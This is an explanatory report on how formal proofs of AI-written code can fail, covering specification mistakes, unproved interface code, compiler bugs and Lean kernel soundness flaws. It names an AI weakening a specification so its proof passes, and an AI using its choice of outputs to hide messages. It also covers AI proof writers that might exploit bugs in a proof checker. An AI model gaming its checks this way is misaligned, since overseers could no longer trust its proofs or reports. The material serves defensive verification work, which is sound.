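An AI can also do harm through its choice among permitted outputs, for instance by using that choice to encode a hidden message. If the rules let an agent refund any whole number of cents from 1 to 4,000, its choice can carry almost 12 bits of information. Ammann proposes that the verifier also require a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI could then only give that answer or decline, a choice that carries at most one bit. Few everyday tasks have a single correct answer, so this protection suits mathematics better than customer service.

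### When AI writes the specification too

If an AI writes a program and its proof, nobody has to trust the AI about the proof, because the proof assistant rejects a wrong one. But the proof assistant doesn't check whether the specification is right, and an AI could get it wrong without any intent to deceive. An AI that can't prove its refund parser correct might drop the condition `amount <= paid` from the specification, after which the proof goes through. It could also misread the shop's policy and put the same mistake in the code and the specification, and the two would still match.

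Reviewers can share a mistake as well. The airline policy that Yu and colleagues used says that basic economy flights "cannot be modified", but it allows a change of cabin. NOMOS produced a rule that blocks cabin changes too. The handwritten rules that the team used to score the results had the same flaw, so both sets agreed on all 228 calls that NOMOS would have refused. A separate review by another language model found the mistake, but in 30 of that model's 77 disagreements with the handwritten rules, the records showed that it had the facts wrong.

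Ammann argues that as AI takes over proofs, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people then have to audit. Ramananandro reaches the same conclusion about formats, because neither old code nor documents can be relied on to define a format correctly. Ramananandro also notes that people have reason to trust a specification they wrote themselves, and lose that reason when an AI writes it.

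Reading a specification is less work than reading the code. For example, 3DGen's description of UDP has seven lines, while the C code generated from it has 158. Reviewers can also judge examples instead of formulas. When two draft specifications differ, 3DTestGen can produce a packet that one accepts and the other rejects, and an engineer can look up which is right. Similarly, a shop manager who can't read Cedar could say whether a $25 refund on day 31 should be allowed.

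Who should review a specification depends on what it covers. A network engineer can settle a question about UDP, and a manager can decide the shop's refund policy. For systems that could harm the public, Dalrymple and colleagues say society should ideally set the acceptable level of risk through collective deliberation. ARIA funds research on how to do that, including how to combine the views of people who disagree.

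## What lies outside the proof

Suppose the shop's specification is right, and AI agents have written a refund parser with a proof that it meets the specification. Other code still has to pass messages to the parser and act on its results. A compiler has to translate the parser into machine instructions, and a proof checker has to check the proof correctly. All of these have failed in real projects, and several researchers have counted the bugs by where they occurred.

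### Code next to the proof

lean-zip is a version of zlib, a widely used compression library, that ten AI agents wrote in Lean and proved correct on their own. One of its main theorems covers all data shorter than one gigabyte: compressing the data and then decompressing it gives back the original.

In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (April 2026), the blogger kirancodes described using another AI agent, Claude, to try to break lean-zip. kirancodes first removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not see that the code had a proof and stop early. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours on six parts of the library and tried 48 hand-made files modelled on known zlib flaws. In 105,823,818 runs, it found no memory error in lean-zip's own code.

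The code in lean-zip that opens ZIP files had a bug that could crash the program. A ZIP file's header gives the length of the compressed data, and lean-zip reserved that much memory without checking the length against the size of the file. A 156-byte file with a stated length of several exabytes could therefore cause a crash. The agents had proved the compression code correct, but they had proved no theorems about this parser, which is the first part of the program to handle an untrusted file.

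The second bug was in Lean's runtime, a C++ library that manages memory for every compiled Lean program. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserved *n* + 24. If *n* is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wraps round to 23. The runtime then reserved only 23 bytes and could copy a whole file into them. Every version of Lean 4 had this flaw until version 4.29.1, released on 14 April (Lean, 2026). The fix also stops the program when similar calculations elsewhere would overflow. Policy checkers written in Lean, such as LeanGuard, rely on the same runtime.

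The compression code's clean result is encouraging, but it may not be due entirely to the proof. The round-trip theorem covers only data that lean-zip compressed itself, while an attacker's file can contain anything. Lean is also memory-safe, so an unproved Lean program would probably have had few memory errors too. kirancodes did not test one for comparison.

### A verified compiler among ordinary ones

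Yang, Chen and colleagues presented Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs, in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. Any difference meant that at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs to 11 development teams. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

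One of the 11 was CompCert, the compiler with its own correctness proof. Csmith found six bugs that made it produce wrong code, all in the front end, which the proof did not cover at the time. One test checked whether −1 is less than or equal to a value that can only be 0 or 1. This is always true, but CompCert's code evaluated it as false, apparently because it converted −1 to a very large positive number. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to cover such conversions.

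Two more bugs came from CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor. One instruction on the real processor stores a number in 16 bits, but the model set no limit on the number's size, so CompCert could produce an instruction that does not exist. The assembler, which handles the compiler's output next, rejected it.

Yang and colleagues found no bugs in the proved middle stages of CompCert, where the other compilers had many of theirs. After about six processor-years of testing, Csmith could not make the newest version of CompCert produce wrong code, and no other compiler passed this test. This is probably the best evidence that a proof removes bugs, because the same tests found many in comparable compilers that had no proof. The tests covered only part of C, though, since Csmith's programs contained no floating-point numbers, strings or recursion. Regehr, one of Csmith's developers, later pointed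 out that confidence in CompCert also depends on whether its formal descriptions of C and of the processor are right.

### Verified servers and their interfaces

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research systems that keep copies of the same data on several machines. IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar each have a machine-checked proof that the copies stay consistent in a particular sense. The researchers read the code, tested it with faulty networks and disks, and found 16 bugs:

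| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code between the proved program and the network or disk | 11 | A server assumed that one network read returns a whole request, and crashed on part of one |
| Specification | 2 | The specification did not require a repeated request to take effect only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | Incompatible libraries let a tool accept incorrect programs |
| The proved protocols | 0 | |

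Several of the 11 interface bugs were parsing bugs. Verdi separated commands with spaces and line breaks but did not escape these characters inside a command's arguments, so a client could send one request that the server read as several. Fonseca and colleagues estimate that proofs about the communication code would have prevented about half of the interface bugs. Verified parsers and serializers can provide such proofs.

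One specification bug would matter to the shop. If a customer's connection fails and the agent sends a refund request again, the payment system should pay only once. IronFleet handled repeated requests correctly, but its specification did not require this. The researchers switched off this handling by changing seven lines, and the proof still succeeded. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and that their definition of correctness did not include this property.

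The proved code contributed to one crash. In Verdi, a function generated from proved code called itself once for every entry that another server had missed, and ran out of stack when that server was more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof did not cover stack use. Fonseca and colleagues class this as an interface bug because the stack limit came from the environment the code ran in.

The study took more than eight months and included a specific search for mistakes in the protocols, which are hard to get right. Its review of known bugs in mature systems without proofs turned up many such mistakes. The absence of protocol bugs in the table is therefore unlikely to be an accident, although three prototypes are a small sample. IronFleet, which had the least unproved code of the three, had no interface bugs.

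### The libcrux dispute

In these studies, it was fairly clear which code had a proof, but users of a library may have to rely on its documentation to find out. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs, two cryptographic libraries from Cryspen (called CE Labs in the paper's current version). Cryspen advertised formal verification as a strength of its software. Nine of the vulnerabilities were in code without a proof, and the other four were in specifications and proofs.

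One of the nine bugs made the messaging app Signal fail to decrypt some messages, because two versions of the same code ordered bytes differently. In another, a 32-bit counter in the hpke-rs library silently returned to zero after about 4.3 billion messages. The library used this counter to produce numbers that must never repeat, and with some ciphers a repeat lets an attacker forge messages.

Symbolic Software (2026), Kobeissi's audit firm, published the first findings on 5 February. Cryspen's co-founder Bhargavan (2026) replied a week later in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that bugs in verified projects repeatedly turn up in wrappers and platform-specific code, while large verified components remain free of them. Bhargavan acknowledged two of the bugs and added, "So far, no bugs have been found in the verified code".

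Symbolic Software then looked for some. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* describes three, all in the part of libcrux that implements ML-KEM, a standard for exchanging keys that is meant to withstand quantum computers. ML-KEM saves space by rounding numbers to *d* bits. To restore a number *y*, a program multiplies it by 3,329, divides by 2*ᵈ* and rounds to the nearest whole number. Computers usually do this by adding half the divisor first and then rounding down:

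```
standard:       (3329 * y + 2^(d-1)) / 2^d
specification:  (3329 * y + 1664)    / 2^d
```

The specification used 1,664, which is half of 3,329, rounded down. That is correct for compression, where 3,329 is the divisor. With *d* = 1 and *y* = 0, the standard gives 0 and the specification gives 832. Symbolic Software writes that the two formulas disagree on every input for all five sizes it lists, which slightly overstates the error, because both give 0 when *d* = 11 and *y* = 0.

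The program that users ran had the correct formula. An attempt to complete the proof would have failed and exposed the mistake in the specification, but Cryspen's build accepted the module without checking the proof. A second mistake, a missing step in the specification of encryption, went unnoticed for the same reason. The program was correct in that case too.

The third bug was a false lemma that numbers from 0 to 4,095 always fit into a single bit. The build skipped slow proofs by default, and Symbolic Software found no automated job that switched them on. A status page still listed the module as fully verified, though a comment in the file gave a lower status. Bhargavan had written that every change to the code must pass verification again before Cryspen accepts it.

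Whether these were bugs "in the verified code" depends on what the phrase covers. Bhargavan's statement can be defended if it means only code with a proof that F* had checked, but it is wrong if it includes everything that Cryspen's documentation listed as verified. The second reading matters more to users, who rely on the documentation when they choose a library.

The two sides also disagreed about conduct. Symbolic Software complained that Cryspen had blocked its account, closed its proposed fixes and left the most serious flaws out of its reply. Bhargavan later told The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories", according to *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a flyingpenguin blog post that openly takes Kobeissi's side. By April, Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) counted 16 vulnerabilities in six of Cryspen's projects.

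Some evidence also favours libcrux. The blogger bshastry compared its ML-KEM code with other implementations in about ten million runs and found no disagreement. This fits Symbolic Software's finding that the program was correct where the specification had errors. This evidence doesn't apply to hpke-rs, which had several of the serious flaws.

Kobeissi found the same types of failure in the verified parts of an AWS cryptographic library, but also found that the two companies differ considerably in how they run their proofs and document the proofs' limits. A buyer of a verified parser could reasonably ask which proofs the supplier ran on the exact version it delivered.

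### Two routes through F*

*Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026), a companion paper, examines hax, the tool Cryspen uses to translate Rust programs into F* for verification. It describes three ways a proof about the translation can fail to hold for the original program. The translation can change what the program means, or treat an operation as trusted without stating what it guarantees. A developer can also insert unproved assumptions.

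Kobeissi wrote five programs to demonstrate these gaps. Each one compiles, passes its tests and goes through hax without a warning, yet has a security flaw. The programs were built for this purpose, so they show that hax can miss such flaws, but not how often it does so in practice. Such flaws would matter more if the developer were an AI agent that had to deliver a finished proof, because an agent may try many more shortcuts than a person would.

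The findings about hax's translation don't apply to EverParse, which doesn't use hax. Hax translates a Rust program into F* for checking, but people run the original Rust. An EverParse parser is verified in F* first, and KaRaMeL then translates it into C, so users still have to trust KaRaMeL. F* lets developers assume facts without proof with either tool, so a reviewer of an EverParse project should look for such assumptions too.

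HACL*, an older cryptographic library, is a better comparison for EverParse because it also goes from F* to C through KaRaMeL. Its developers wrote 245,000 lines of F*, which produce 135,000 lines of C and assembly. Another 1,800 lines of supporting C, a little over 1% of the code that runs, have no proof. Bhargavan, who worked on HACL*, reports that in nine years of use the team twice found mistakes in its specifications. More often, users found bugs in the supporting C, for example in code that handles byte order on machines the team had not tested. The validator for the shop's refund reads each number with a byte-order function of this kind, `Load32Le`.

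### A false proof that two checkers accepted

All of these proofs depend on the program that checks them. In Lean, that program is the kernel, a fairly small component that checks every step. Because the kernel could have bugs, cautious users also export the proof and run it through a separately written checker, such as nanoda.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The proof was wrong, but Lean's kernel, the program that checks proofs, accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker. A flaw in the kernel let a malicious proof make the kernel accept any statement, including that a faulty parser is correct.

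Kiran Gopinathan found the flaw and reported it on 28 July. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), says the team posted a fix one hour later. Lean 4.32.2, released the same day, included the fix. The flaw also affected comparator, the recommended tool for checking Lean proofs from untrusted sources, and lean4lean, an unfinished project to verify a Lean kernel. Nanoda had a different bug, which its developers had fixed a week before Gopinathan's report.

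Lean's front end would have caught the error in an ordinary proof, so someone could trigger the flaw only by bypassing the front end. The flaw therefore gives little reason to doubt proofs by honest authors, but it matters more for proofs that serve as evidence. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) points out that the highest levels of an international security certification require formal proofs. Anyone who had used Lean for such a certification would need to recheck the proofs with the repaired kernel.

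The case also started an argument about whether a second checker is worth having. Paulson (2026) wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* on 30 July that, as far as Paulson knew, no independent checker had ever caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Paulson compared using a second checker to towing a spare car that turns out to be broken too. De Moura replied two days later that the false proof needed two unrelated bugs in two programs, which is much harder to arrange than one.

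De Moura also had new evidence. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had searched the kernel with an AI system specialised in security and found more mistakes, all of which nanoda caught. This only partly answers Paulson's objection, because the mistakes came from a deliberate search and not from a false proof that somebody was trying to pass off as real. But it shows that the two programs mostly fail in different places, as long as users keep both up to date. The notes for Lean 4.33.0, released on 10 August, list 12 changes to the kernel. Two of them fixed flaws that could have misled people who used comparator without an additional checker.

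### Proofs that come from an AI

Proof checking used to protect mainly against honest mistakes. An AI system that writes proofs can search for a weakness in the checker as easily as for a proof, and it might find the weakness first. De Moura said of the July flaw that "this is going to keep happening". Six days before the report, Lean had repaired another kernel flaw, which Patrick Hulin had found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol.

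The danger that an agent will exploit a bug in Lean unprompted is so far hypothetical. Breitner, who works on Lean, reports in *Riemann con leche* (2026) not having seen any agent try this without being asked. However, AI has made such bugs much easier for both attackers and defenders to find.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) recommends tests for anyone who receives an AI-written Lean proof. The blog notes that OpenAI had released 722 mathematics papers the month before, about 45% of them with Lean code, and that in many cases nobody had yet applied these tests systematically. The first large public example came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, in 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers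 certified it within a day by confirming four things:

- **The statement is right.** It came from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had already reviewed it.
- **The code compiles.** Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained the same proof file.
- **The code proves that statement.** Two independent tools compared the theorem with the version in Mathlib.
- **The proof is valid.** Lean's kernel and several other checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it.

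The checkers worked on an exported file that cannot run any code, so nothing hidden in the 17 million lines could interfere with them. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, assuming that ordinary set theory is consistent. Breitner, who created con-leche, began working on the problem because of the kernel bugs found that summer. Someone still has to check con-leche's proof and compile the program, but an attacker would now have to defeat con-leche as well as all the other checkers.

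If an AI wrote the refund parser in Lean, the shop could run the last three checks almost unchanged. The first would be harder because the shop's definition of a valid refund is new, and perhaps two people have read it. Mathematicians have long known what the Riemann hypothesis means, and people would have noticed a wrong version in Mathlib.

EverParse's users have fewer options for the fourth check. F* uses Z3 to decide whether a formula holds and normally accepts the result without recording every step of a proof, so there is no complete proof file to give to a second checker. This matters little while people at Microsoft write the proofs for their own products, but it would matter more if an unknown AI agent supplied the F* code, because no independent check would catch an error caused by a bug in F* or Z3.

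### Compiler, processor and time

A proof covers a program's definition, but computers run the compiled version. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* described a Lean function that extracts part of a text. For extremely large positions, the function's definition gives an empty result, but the compiled code returned the whole text. A parser that used this function with such a position could be proved correct and still return the wrong data.

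The same mismatch allowed a false proof, but only with an option that tells Lean to trust compiled code. Lean lists this option among the proof's assumptions, where a careful reader can see it. The kernel was not at fault. Lean's developers fixed the memory error within about three hours of the report and the remaining mismatch within five days.

C compilers can also remove a safety check. Yang and colleagues describe a case in Native Client, Google's sandbox for machine code. After a routine rewrite, one of its checks used an operation whose result the C standard leaves undefined. The standard lets a compiler do anything with such an operation, and the compiler turned the check into an instruction with no effect.

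There is no comparable count for hardware. Fonseca and colleagues include the processor and the operating system among the parts that every proof in their study relies on, but they did not look for bugs in them. Working hardware is also one of the nine assumptions of the access-control gate from Otago.

Cryptographers try to prevent timing leaks by writing code that takes the same time to run whatever the secret is. According to Bhargavan, compilers sometimes change such code so that it takes different paths for different secrets, and Cryspen doesn't guarantee that its compiled libraries are free of this problem. The risk is small for a refund parser, which handles few secrets, but greater for the part of a gate that checks login tokens.

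### Before and after the check

An approved message can change on its way to the tool. In Chapar, one of the systems that Fonseca and colleagues studied, when a message was too large to send, its first part stayed in a buffer in the programming language's standard library. The next message could then go out with the leftover data attached. The receiving server accepted this data as valid and stored values that no client had sent. If the shop's refund checker used the same library to pass on its messages, part of a failed request could end up in the next approved one.

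Other calls bypass the checker entirely, as they did on 16 paths around Governed MCP's gate. To find such paths, someone has to list everything the agent can reach and update the list whenever the agent gets a new tool.
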